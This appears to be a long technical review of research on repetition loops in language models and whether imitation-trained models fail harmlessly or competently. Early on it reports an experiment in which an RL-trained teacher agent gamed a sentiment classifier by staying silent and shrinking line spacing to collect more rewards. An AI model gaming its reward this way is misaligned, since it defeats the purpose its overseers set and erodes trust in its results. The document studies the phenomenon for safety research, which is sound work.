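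The paper's theorem generalises this example. Once something unprecedented happens, some policy earns close to the highest possible score at a total penalty no greater than the lengths of a few descriptions, mainly those of the event and the scoring rule, plus a constant. This limit does not depend on the demonstrator's good character. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still unprecedented, and it helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to the experience of self-driving car companies, which have enormous datasets and still encounter road conditions that nobody recorded.

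They also ran an experiment in which Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model, wrote a student's side of a conversation and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. An automatic classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and the agent received a higher reward for more positive replies. The agent could depart from Mixtral by at most 10 nats over a whole 256-token conversation in some runs, and by at most 20 in others.

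With 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. It incurred most of the penalty in the first few silent turns. With 10 nats, the agent did the same only some of the time. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred unmodified Mixtral as the teacher in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

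A limit of 10 nats means, roughly, that the agent can routinely do anything the base model does at least once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would repeatedly respond with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one of 22,000 conversations. If they are right, the base model overestimated how often real teachers respond with silence, and reinforcement learning exploited that error.

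The blank lines that make up most of the transcript served to get a higher score, although a reader who saw only the transcript might well take them for degeneration. This was a small competent failure, even though it was harmless and easy to notice.

The experiment confirms only part of the theory. The proof relies on near-optimal behaviour being simple to describe. Silence is simple, but not because it is optimal, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The theorem's ideal imitator is also impossible to build. As a remedy, they propose replacing the base model with the cautious imitator that asks for help when its candidate models disagree. Penalising departures from that imitator would, with high probability, be at least as strict as penalising departures from the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows a practical way to approximate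 the cautious imitator.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes another theoretical remedy. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent initially considers a very large negative reward possible. After a long run of good rewards, it avoids novel schemes because they might bring that negative reward. It also hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls below a fixed threshold.

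Cohen and Hutter, who wrote *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* with two others, argue elsewhere that imitation is probably safe. The two positions are consistent because an imitator that gives a bad action a tiny probability will rarely take it, while reinforcement learning searches for such actions and makes them common if they are rewarded. Cohen and Hutter therefore want regulators to restrict the spread of long-term planners and to treat imitators differently. But imitators still take rare actions. Something a base model does once in 22,000 conversations will happen about 45 times in a million conversations, even without reward training.

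### What this view predicts

If this view is right, a pretrained model in a strange context should sometimes produce fluent text that consistently serves a goal the user did not ask for. The goal should depend on clues in the context. If Krueger is right, it will resemble what the demonstrators wanted, with some limit or exception missing. If the failure comes from the model predicting an author, the goal should be whatever that author would want, and it should change when an experimenter changes the evidence about who is writing, for instance by giving the text a date before AI systems could write.

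The view also predicts that better models will loop less and plan better, so a growing share of their remaining failures will be purposeful. Competent failures could also become more frequent in absolute terms as AI systems write more of the text that later models learn from and more kinds of excellent work come to look machine-made. If stronger pretrained models kept collapsing into loops and noise in the same strange contexts as weaker ones, that would count against the whole argument.

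Models trained on rewards provide only indirect evidence about whether an imitator can fail competently. If such a model ran a business and lied to suppliers to increase profit, a model trained only to imitate might not have told the same lies.

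## The view that loops come from decoding and imperfect learning

A third view holds that repetition loops come from the way software picks tokens and from gaps in what the model learned. If so, we can learn little from them about what the model would aim at, if anything, far from its training data. Loops would then be equally poor evidence for and against the expectation that an imitator fails weakly, even though they appear to support it.

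Experiments support the technical part of this view fairly well. The part about aims is an inference that the experimenters themselves do not draw.

### The most probable text is not typical text

The experiments on decoding go back to GPT-2. Holtzman and colleagues gave short openings from web pages to a version with 762 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The pages were not in its training data. They compared the continuations it produced under different decoding methods, using 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. A passage counted as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

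| Source of the text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.3 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |
| Sampling from unaltered probabilities | 0.22% | 22.7 |

Beam search extends several continuations in parallel (16 in this case) and keeps the ones with the highest total probability. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. A perplexity of 12.4 corresponds to an average probability of about 8% per token, and 1.5 to about 67%.

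The same network looped in nearly three passages out of four or in fewer than one in 400, depending on a software setting. When the software sampled from the network's unaltered probabilities, the output looped slightly less often than human writing did. But the software kept drawing unlikely tokens, so those passages had much higher perplexity than human text, and many made little sense. One prompt was about a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search continued it by repeating the name of a Mexican university, while unaltered sampling produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" and an unexplained remark about lunch. Nucleus sampling mostly avoided both problems, although one of its stories about stranded whales drifted onto the subject of birds.

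Greedy decoding and beam search both look for highly probable text, and a loop is far more probable than any single passage of ordinary prose. At 8% per token, a 200-token passage of prose has a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁹, while a loop of the same length, at 67% per token, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁵. A more thorough search would therefore not help. When Holtzman and colleagues widened the beam search to 64 candidates on the unicorn prompt, GPT-2 stopped without writing anything. Sampling produces varied prose because there are so many more varied passages than loops.

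They conjectured that human writing keeps turning to less predictable, more informative words because people avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed. They also thought larger models were unlikely to solve the problem if developers kept training them to predict one word at a time.

More recent work confirms that changing only the decoding can suppress loops. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that lowers a token's probability only if the token would extend an exact repeat of earlier text, and lowers it more for longer repeats. In three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the share of tokens that continued a repeat of at least four earlier tokens fell from 12.4% to 6.5%. Adjusting probabilities equally often, but without regard to repetition, left the share at 12.1%. The rule also roughly halved repetition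 in compressed versions of two much larger models, with 70 and 120 billion parameters. A penalty on exact repetition should reduce it whatever the cause, so these results don't show that decoding caused the loops.

### Reasoning models on exam problems

Looping became less severe as models grew and their instruction data improved, but it returned with reasoning models. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as a loop if it repeated any 30-token string at least 20 times.

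The definition is deliberately strict. Counting instead any ten-token string that appeared ten times raised the rate for one model under greedy decoding from 30% to 84%. Nearly all the extra cases inspected were harmless, such as a formula that had to be repeated in the working.

Several of the models learned to reason by distillation, in which developers train a student model to reproduce text that a stronger teacher model wrote. Distillation is imitation learning with a machine as the demonstrator. The loops of a distilled student are therefore failures of imitation, even if its teacher had reinforcement learning. These are the results at temperature zero:

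| Model | Parameters | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 (student of QwQ) | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 (student of QwQ) | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ (teacher) | 32 billion | 4% |

A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher. The smaller OpenThinker3 model looped more than seven times as often as its teacher, QwQ, so most of its loops must come from something it failed to learn.

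Models also generally loop more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. Under greedy decoding, the smaller OpenThinker3 looped on 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception, looping more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely, and they reached that point more often when the problem was easy.

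The Phi-4 family also allows a rough check on whether reinforcement learning affects looping. The reasoning version trained without it looped in 43% of responses, and the one trained with a small amount looped in 45%. The original instruction-tuned Phi-4, which does not write long chains of thought, hardly looped. Pipis and colleagues suggest that reasoning models loop more because their training text is full of restating, checking and starting again.

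Not every study finds that larger models loop less. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant correlation between looping and either model size or distillation. Its test, LoopBench, has 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, such as calculating square roots to many digits and solving Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The results for the Qwen3 reasoning models suggest why the two studies differ. From the 8-billion-parameter version to the 32-billion, loops of repeated sentences fell from 10.4% of responses to 4.3%, but loops of repeated digits rose from 18.9% to 26.4%, so the total hardly changed.

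Sentence loops were also rare in base models. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had a sentence-loop rate of 1.7%, whereas about a fifth of its responses had digit loops. So an explanation of loops in written reasoning may not cover loops in long calculations.

### Hedging over steps that are hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues describe two ways imperfect learning can produce a loop. In one, the student model can't determine the next step and has an easy alternative.

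Suppose a teacher model is writing proofs, and at a certain kind of point it takes the next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The right next step is one of five, depending on the problem, and the student model can't predict which one a given problem needs. Restating is easy to learn because the fact is already in the context.

| Action | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
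| The correct step | 70% | 14% |
| Four steps that suit other problems | 0% | 14% each |
| Restate the fact | 30% | 30% |

Under greedy decoding, the teacher takes the correct step. The student restates the fact because 30% is more than 14%. It then faces almost the same choice and restates the fact again.

Proposition 3.1 in the paper gives the general rule. There are n kinds of context, all equally common, and each has its own correct step. The teacher takes that step with probability 1 − p and an easy action with probability p. If the student can't distinguish the contexts, its training score is highest when

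P(easy action) = p

P(each of the n steps) = (1 − p) / n

When p is 0.3, three indistinguishable steps are enough to make greedy decoding choose the easy action, because 0.7 divided by 3 is about 0.23, which is less than 0.3.

The student spreads its probability because training scores it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the step in the training data. In the example, its average score per decision is 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.14, or −1.74. If it put 66% on one step and 1% on each of the other four, its average score would fall to −3.00, because the 66% step would be wrong for four problems out of five. Spreading the probability gives the best average score the student can get from what it has learned, and it leads to a loop only under greedy decoding.

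In a language model, each "action" is a run of many tokens. The same reasoning applies, because the log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Real students can usually tell two contexts apart to some extent, so the proposition describes the extreme case of an effect that varies in degree.

One loop from the smaller OpenThinker3 model looks like such a case. The task was to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G when twelve letters are paired at random to make six two-letter words. The model correctly worked out the number of pairings, then kept repeating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order.

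Pipis and colleagues cut the response off just before the final loop and had QwQ, the teacher, continue from there under greedy decoding. QwQ never looped in five attempts and made substantial progress each time, though some of its answers missed a case. The student looped in all five of its attempts from the same point. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's contained a key insight into the problem.

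A transcript can't show exactly which steps the student failed to distinguish. To test the mechanism with known probabilities, Pipis and colleagues trained an 85-million-parameter network on walks through star-shaped graphs. In each graph, a start point leads to a hub with five outgoing branches. The prompt lists all the connections, the start and a goal at the tip of one branch. At each move, the training walks go one step towards the goal with probability 0.7 and return to the start with probability 0.3.

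The only hard step is at the hub, since everywhere else there is just one way forward. At the hub, the network has to choose the branch that ends at the goal, and it didn't learn to do this in training. Under greedy decoding, it mostly went back and forth between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, whereas choosing a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

When the branches were shorter, the same network learned the choice at the hub and stopped looping. Even with these short branches, a two-layer network still returned from the hub to the start about ten times per walk on average and a one-layer network about 53 times, while the full twelve-layer network never did. This supports the idea that limited capacity is one reason small reasoning models loop more.

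### Errors that recur at the same decision

A model can also loop while making real attempts at a problem, if it makes the same mistake each time. In another contest problem, the smaller OpenThinker3 had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. A mistake in its working implied that the last digit was zero, which is impossible. The model noted the contradiction and started again, but it repeated the mistake and reached the same contradiction several times in a row.

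Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the star graph without any hard decision. In the new training walks, each branch has a 20% chance of being chosen at the hub. The walk follows the branch to its tip and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. The trained network gave each branch a probability close to 20%, but slightly higher for some, and the same branches tended to have the higher probabilities when the walk returned to the hub.

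These small errors had a large effect under greedy decoding. The network visited its most frequent branch almost 12 times per walk on average and found the goal in only 44% of cases. From one visit to the hub to the next, the top-ranked option stayed the same 80% of the time. Part of this persistence must come from the probabilities the network learned, and not just from the network copying its previous choice, because the second-ranked option also stayed the same 60% of the time and greedy decoding never chooses that one.

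Better training data removed the problem. When the training walks lowered the probability of each visited branch by ten percentage points and favoured the unvisited ones, the network never revisited a branch and always found the goal.

### What a higher temperature repairs

The proof example shows why temperature has a strong effect. If the student's probabilities stay at 30% for restating the fact and 14% for each of the five steps, it restates the fact 30% of the time at temperature 1, 48% at temperature 0.5, 90% at temperature 0.2 and always at temperature 0. The chance of restating it 20 times in a row is about one in 29 billion at temperature 1 and 12% at temperature 0.2. Real loops last longer than they would with fixed probabilities because each repetition tends to make the next more probable.

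All nine of the open reasoning models looped less as the temperature rose. But Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap, because it does not teach the model the missing step. In a version of the star graph where the training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the network at temperature 1 escaped its loops but still wandered, and its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Where the only errors were the slight preferences for certain branches, its walks at temperature 1 were no longer than the teacher's. Raising the temperature therefore works well for small errors but poorly when the model never learned a step. The OpenThinker3 students also still wrote longer responses than QwQ at temperatures where they rarely looped.

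The effect extends beyond small open models. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower settings may cause "looping or degraded performance", particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. For the later Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google's software ignores any temperature the user sets.

Digit loops are harder to remove. Duan and colleagues still found them at temperature 1.0. With the developers' default settings, Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode looped on 5.3% of LoopBench tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%, almost always with digits. Neither looped on the 2025 AIME problems. Some repetition in long calculations is correct. The decimal form of one seventh repeats the digits 142857 forever, so a model that writes it out has to keep count and stop at the requested digit.

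### What a loop reveals about a model's aims

These results weaken the case for treating loops as a sign of how an imitator behaves far from its training data. Reasoning models looped on ordinary contest mathematics problems, which are a standard task for them. A model that loops after a very strange prompt may also be doing so because it has not learned the next step. In addition, the same model can loop at temperature 0 and finish the problem at temperature 1, even though changing the temperature does not change the model's aims, if it has any.

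Loops on ordinary problems may still be related to leaving the training data, because an ordinary prompt can lead to an unusual context. In the problem about divisibility by 22, the student eventually got stuck listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. When Pipis and colleagues had the teacher, QwQ, continue from that point, it fell into the same loop every time under greedy decoding, although it had escaped easily from an earlier point in the same response. They suggest that the student's confused and repetitive text may have confused the teacher as well.

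People who expect imitators to fail weakly can also cite the hedging mechanism. The student lacks guidance on which step to take, so it spreads its probability over the options and falls back on something harmless. This resembles the argument that a model without guidance makes undirected errors.

But Proposition 3.1 doesn't imply that the fallback is harmless. The easy action is whichever one was common and easy to learn in the training text, and in written reasoning that happens to be restating a fact. Suppose a customer service agent learned from staff who arranged one of five repairs in 70% of cases and gave a full refund in the other 30%. If it couldn't tell which fault needed which repair, greedy decoding would make it refund every customer. This would be an expensive mistake, even though the agent had no goal of its own.

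The same calculation applies to a choice between aims. Suppose an odd context prevents a model from identifying which of six purposes an email should serve, although it can write a good email for any of them. If the model assigns a probability of 30% to a demand for payment and 14% to each of the other purposes, greedy decoding will produce a well-written demand for payment every time. Sampling would vary the purpose, but the unwanted emails would still be well written.

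Most of the loops on exam problems involve a missing step rather than an uncertain aim. A competent failure requires skill, and these loops occur where the model lacks the skill to continue, so they can't show how often competent failures would happen. They are also weak evidence about imitation of humans, because QwQ was trained with reinforcement learning and its students may have picked up their habit of rechecking from it.

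A better test would use contexts where a model can do several things well and lacks only guidance about which to do. It would also have to count other failures as well as loops, because a stronger model that lacks the knowledge to continue often makes up something plausible instead of repeating itself.

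## Why a loop, once started, continues

Each time a model repeats a sentence, the copy becomes part of the context. In the models that researchers have measured, this usually makes another copy more likely, an effect called self-reinforcement. A step that is hard to learn may explain why a model repeats a sentence once, but not why it keeps repeating it.

### How each copy makes the next more likely

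Xu and colleagues made the first close measurement of self-reinforcement. They used a 750-million-parameter model trained only on Wikipedia articles, so instruction tuning or reinforcement learning could not have caused any self-reinforcement they found. They repeated a sentence in the context up to 100 times and recorded the probability the model gave each token in every copy. With "I love oranges", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

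The test used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. After one copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. The random strings followed the same pattern, so the text does not have to make sense for the effect to occur.

Sentences that were more probable to begin with gained probability faster and reached a higher maximum. They also needed a smaller increase to start looping, because greedy decoding repeats a token as soon as it becomes the most probable option, and a token that starts at 30% is much closer to that point than one that starts at 0.01%. A model's own text is therefore especially easy to repeat, because greedy decoding produces sentences to which the model already assigns high probability.

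### How long a loop can last

A loop's length depends on how quickly the chance of leaving it shrinks. In one hypothetical loop, the chance of another repeat after n copies is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so it rises from 50% to 75%, then 87.5%, and so on. In another, the chance stays at 90%.

| Copies so far | Rising loop: chance of another repeat | Rising loop: chance of lasting this long and repeating again | Constant loop: chance of lasting this long and repeating again |
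|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 37.5% | 81% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 32.8% | 72.9% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 29.8% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 28.9% | 34.9% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 28.9% | 12.2% |

A loop that has a constant 10% chance of ending at each copy will eventually end, although it has a 12% chance of lasting 20 more copies. If the chance of continuing rises with each copy, half of the loops end after one copy, but about 29% never end.

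*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) proves the general rule. The chance that a loop survives is the product of the chances of each further repeat. If the software samples from the whole vocabulary, a loop can last forever only if the chances of leaving at each copy add up to a finite total. In the rising loop they add up to 1 (50% + 25% + 12.5% and so on), while in the constant loop their total grows without limit.

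Chen and Wang also repeated sentences up to 200 times in eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probability of continuing the loop rose steeply over the first few copies and, in most models, slowly after that. By the end, the odds in favour of a typical loop token ranged from about 400 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B to about 66 million to 1 in Gemma 2 9B. If these odds level off, as they did for Xu and colleagues, sampling from the whole vocabulary would eventually end every loop, though possibly long after the model's length limit.

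### Repetition in the training text

Some researchers trace loops to the training data. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) starts with a simplified model that predicts each word only from the word before it. Under greedy decoding, such a model enters a loop as soon as any word recurs. If "council" followed "the" the first time, it will follow "the" every time, and the words after it will repeat in the same order.

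Fu and colleagues attribute loops to words with high inflow, meaning words that many others lead to. A word's inflow is the sum of its probabilities after each possible preceding word. If "the" follows "in" 40% of the time, "near" 30% and "under" 20%, those three words alone give it an inflow of 0.9. Text returns to such a word often, and each time it may repeat what followed the word before.

The simplified model can't reproduce self-reinforcement, because its probabilities are the same after one copy as after fifty. Fu and colleagues extend their analysis to models whose predictions stay close to the simplified model's. But Xu and colleagues' measurements show that real models depend on much more of the context.

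Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that the underlying cause is ordinary repetition in human text. They sorted each of five datasets by how often word pairs recurred, divided it into six parts of equal length and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

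To test whether this correlation was causal, the researchers trained GPT-2 on the full Wikipedia dataset while blocking its access to repeated phrases in the context 60% of the time. As a control, they blocked the same number of tokens at random. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Training | Repeated word pairs under greedy decoding | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
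| Random tokens blocked | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated phrases blocked | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| Human text, for comparison | 3.6% | – |

Blocking repeated phrases removed most of the repetition but also made the model worse at predicting human text. Li and colleagues found a likely reason when they examined 300 repetitions in the Wikipedia text. About half were of grammatical words such as "the", and hiding the earlier occurrence hardly changed the model's predictions. About a quarter were of words tied to the article's subject, and hiding the earlier occurrence made the next one noticeably less probable. Copying from the context therefore helps a model predict the names and topics that recur in any article.

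Li and colleagues also tested whether inflow matters separately from repetition in the training text. Fu and colleagues had proposed merging high-inflow word pairs into single units, which reduced repeated word pairs from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repetitive reduced them to 43.6%, while merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs increased them to 52.4%. So the remedy seems to work mainly by removing repetition from the training text.

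Instruction tuning can reduce looping for the same reason. Llama 2 7B repeated 47.8% of word pairs before fine-tuning and 15.1% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition. Training instead on instructions built from Wikipedia text, which is about twice as repetitive, raised the figure to 54.1%. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show that repetition in the data caused the difference.

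### Copying circuits

Other researchers look for the cause inside the trained network, mainly in induction heads, which are a kind of attention head. An attention head weights each earlier position in the text and carries information forward from the positions with the most weight.

Suppose the context is "The council said it would repair the lamp. The council". As *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) explains, an induction head works together with another head in an earlier layer:

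1. At every position, the earlier head adds information about the token just before. The position of "said" therefore carries a marker for "council".
2. At the latest position, where the token is "council", the induction head gives most weight to earlier positions that carry the marker for "council". Here that is the position of "said".
3. The induction head raises the probability of "said" as the next token.

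Once the software adds "said", the same process favours "it", then "would", until the sentence is complete. After ten copies, ten positions have the matching marker and all favour the same continuation, which may be why its probability keeps rising.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, note that this makes induction heads good at repeating whole sequences, and that the heads can work outside the training distribution as long as the early part of the context is a good guide to the later part. This would explain the random strings, since the process depends on which token followed which, not on what the tokens mean.

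*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models rely on induction heads. The experimenters gave models artificial token sequences whose patterns could be learned only from the context, then switched off these heads. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then did no better than chance, while switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance, so other parts of a larger network may also be able to copy. The experiment tested pattern prediction, so it supports the explanation of loops only indirectly.

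The data and network explanations are compatible. Repetition in human text may teach a network to copy, and the copying circuit may then sustain a loop. Li and colleagues' intervention fits both explanations, because blocking access to repeated phrases during training also removes the examples from which a network would learn to copy.

### Different networks trained on the same text

If only the training text mattered, models of the same size trained on the same text should get stuck equally often. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, checked this in 17 public models. He started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens. At each step, he added the most probable next token and discarded all but the latest two. A run counted as stuck if it reached a token that the model would repeat forever, such as a line break.

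Pythia-160M got stuck in 43% of runs and GPT-Neo-125M in only 5%, although both are transformers of similar size trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text. Vera Zúñiga had committed in advance to withdraw his claim if these two models fell into the same class. Larger GPT-Neo models reached the line break in more than half of their runs but stayed there in fewer than 4%. So the training text may influence which token a run reaches, while something else about the network determines whether it stays. The census doesn't identify that factor, which could be the training schedule, the tokenizer or another difference between the two families.

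The census also provides little evidence that inflow is the cause. In 12 of the 13 models he could compare, the runs' most common endpoint was a high-inflow token. But when he compared each endpoint with 50 tokens that were about as common, its inflow was unusually high in only one model.

A two-token context is too short for self-reinforcement to build up, so the census provides little evidence about loops of whole sentences. In a related test, extending the context to 16 tokens removed the stuck runs in four of six models, and adding nine prompt tokens before the start could also change the result. The comparison is also observational, so it cannot overturn the results of the training experiments by Li and colleagues.

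### When decoding removes the way out

Nucleus sampling usually helps a model avoid loops, but it can also make them permanent. If the threshold is 0.9 and the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.92, the software discards every other token, so that token is certain to be chosen. Chen and Wang call a loop locked when this happens at every position in the repeated passage.

In the tests, half of the sentences had reached this point after 5 copies in one model and after 71 in another, with the other models in between. Over the last ten copies measured, 71% to 100% of test passages were locked, depending on the model. None were locked when the software sampled from the whole vocabulary. A lower temperature can make locking easier. With a temperature of 0.7 applied before the cut-off, a probability of about 82% is enough to lock a token.

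A loop can continue until the length limit without being locked. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured text, such as tables and JSON records. With the developers' recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped until the limit in 59 of 360 responses and Llama 3.1 8B in 54. At temperature 0.6 without any cut-off, no position could lock, but Qwen still looped until the limit in 53 responses and Llama in 40. At temperature 1, these counts fell to 24 and zero.

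Penalties on repeated tokens have a similar weakness. A penalty with a maximum size only raises the probability that repeated tokens must reach before the loop sustains itself, and they can still reach it. A penalty that keeps growing eventually breaks the loop, as long as the model gives some probability to tokens not yet in the context.

DRY, the rule that Weidmann and colleagues tested, applies a larger penalty the longer the exact repeat. To avoid penalising normal formatting, it restarts its count at every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so the count stays low in text made of short lines. When Chen and Wang inserted a colon after every six tokens, 61% of locked passages stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% when they inserted one after every eight.

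They closed this gap by adding a penalty that grows each time the same continuation occurs. Across 1,800 structured responses from five models, the number with loops fell from 167 under DRY to 34, and the number that reached the length limit fell from 150 to zero. Both versions interfere with useful repetition. When a user asked for exact repetition, completion fell from above 90% to about 10%, and DRY's length rule lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Using the new penalty alone restored that accuracy, and only one of the 1,800 structured responses then looped to the length limit.

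### Repairs inside the network

Training can also weaken self-reinforcement. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on passages that repeated one sentence many times, training it to halve each token's probability with every new copy. Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44% to 22%, and the model became slightly better at predicting human text. When Li and colleagues tried the method, the share fell only from 33% to 28%, so the benefit may depend on the model and training setup.

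In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that during a loop some attention heads concentrate on the most recent text. In many models, attention depends on the distance between tokens rather than their absolute positions, so each copy of a repeated passage produces nearly the same attention pattern as the one before. LoopGuard detects the loop while the model is writing and deletes the repeated text from the cache, which stores the network's intermediate results for earlier tokens. It keeps the start of the prompt and a sample of the older text.

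On prompts designed to cause loops, two models with 1 and 1.7 billion parameters looped in 93.5% to 100% of runs without this intervention and in 1.3% to 2.7% with it. Deleting text continually, without waiting for signs of a loop, left the rate at 80%. The paper attributes the stability of loops partly to the cache, but a complete cache only avoids recomputing the same values and should not change the output. The experiment better supports the idea that a loop depends on the network's access to earlier copies of the repeated text, though it covers only two small models under greedy decoding.

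In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied four instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models that often looped when writing long factual lists. Asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model once got most of the first 47 right, then gave "Volans" for every remaining entry. Reversing the effect of a single neuron removed all 13 loops from the 128 responses used to choose the edit. But on 96 new responses, the edit only reduced the number of loops from six to four, removing five and creating three.

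Larger sets of edits worked better. Across the four models, the edits chosen for each one reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 new responses. Most of the improvement came from two models, one with three neurons disabled and the other with 1,062. In some other cases, the chosen edits did no better than random ones. The neurons that seemed most important differed from loop to loop, so the results don't point to a single loop circuit shared by all models.

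Stopping exact repetition did not always restore progress. When allowed longer outputs, the two larger edited models often kept correcting themselves about a fact they couldn't recall. One generated thousands of tokens about the title of a television episode and continued after writing "I am looping".

### Order without progress

A loop is an orderly process, though it may look as if the model has broken down. The text stops making progress but keeps its structure. To repeat a twelve-token sentence forty times, the model has to give the right token a high probability at 480 positions in a row.

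This partly supports the expectation that imitators fail weakly. Induction heads copy a pattern whatever it leads to, so a loop need not work towards any result. But the same evidence counts against the broader idea that a model loses its abilities when its input is unlike its training data. Xu and colleagues' model learned copying from ordinary articles, where it helps to predict names and topics, but the model could also copy strings of random tokens that no article contained. Christiano's argument is compatible with a trained skill like this one operating where it is inappropriate.

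### Whether copying could sustain a harmful pattern

If a context contains the same abusive message or the same command to delete a file ten times, an induction head should favour another copy, just as it would with a harmless sentence. A model without any goal of its own could therefore continue a harmful action that a user, another program or its own earlier mistake had put into the context.

Looping is more of a concern for agents because they often issue commands to other software in structured text. Chen and Wang found that Qwen3-4B looped in none of its responses to prose prompts but in 21% of its responses to structured prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. DRY's penalty is also weakest on structured text.

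Exact copying is limited in the harm it can cause. A model stuck in a loop can send the same payment twenty times, but it can't work out what to do when the bank blocks the account. A competent failure usually requires new steps that suit the situation, which a loop doesn't produce.

Induction heads may do more than copy text exactly, though. Olsson and colleagues argue that these heads play a major part in learning from context in general, including in large models. If so, a context that shows several frauds might lead a model to write a new one of the same kind, with details suited to a new victim. Writing such a fraud would be much closer to a competent failure than a loop is.

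None of these experiments used a harmful pattern, so they leave the question open. A direct test would be to give a base model a context with several harmful actions, each worded differently, and then change the circumstances so that exact repetition no longer worked. Switching off the induction heads would show whether any new harmful action depended on them.

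## What models do with strange inputs and missing knowledge

Loops are easy to see, and larger models and better decoding settings can make them rarer. So whether imitators fail weakly depends on what a better model produces instead when it doesn't know how to continue. Often it writes fluent, specific text that is false.

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) studies repetition and invention together as fallback behaviours, which are what a model produces when it lacks the knowledge to continue correctly.

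### Asking for more facts than exist

The researchers gave models the start of a numbered list to complete. One prompt was "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", although there are only five. The main set had 95 questions like this on well-known subjects, each with far fewer than 25 correct answers. Another 100 list questions came from QAMPARI, a dataset based on Wikipedia. For the hardest test, the researchers replaced the people and other subjects in the QAMPARI questions with invented ones, so a model might have to list 25 manga by the fictitious Haru Tanemura. They also had models write biographies of 125 people, some famous and some very obscure.

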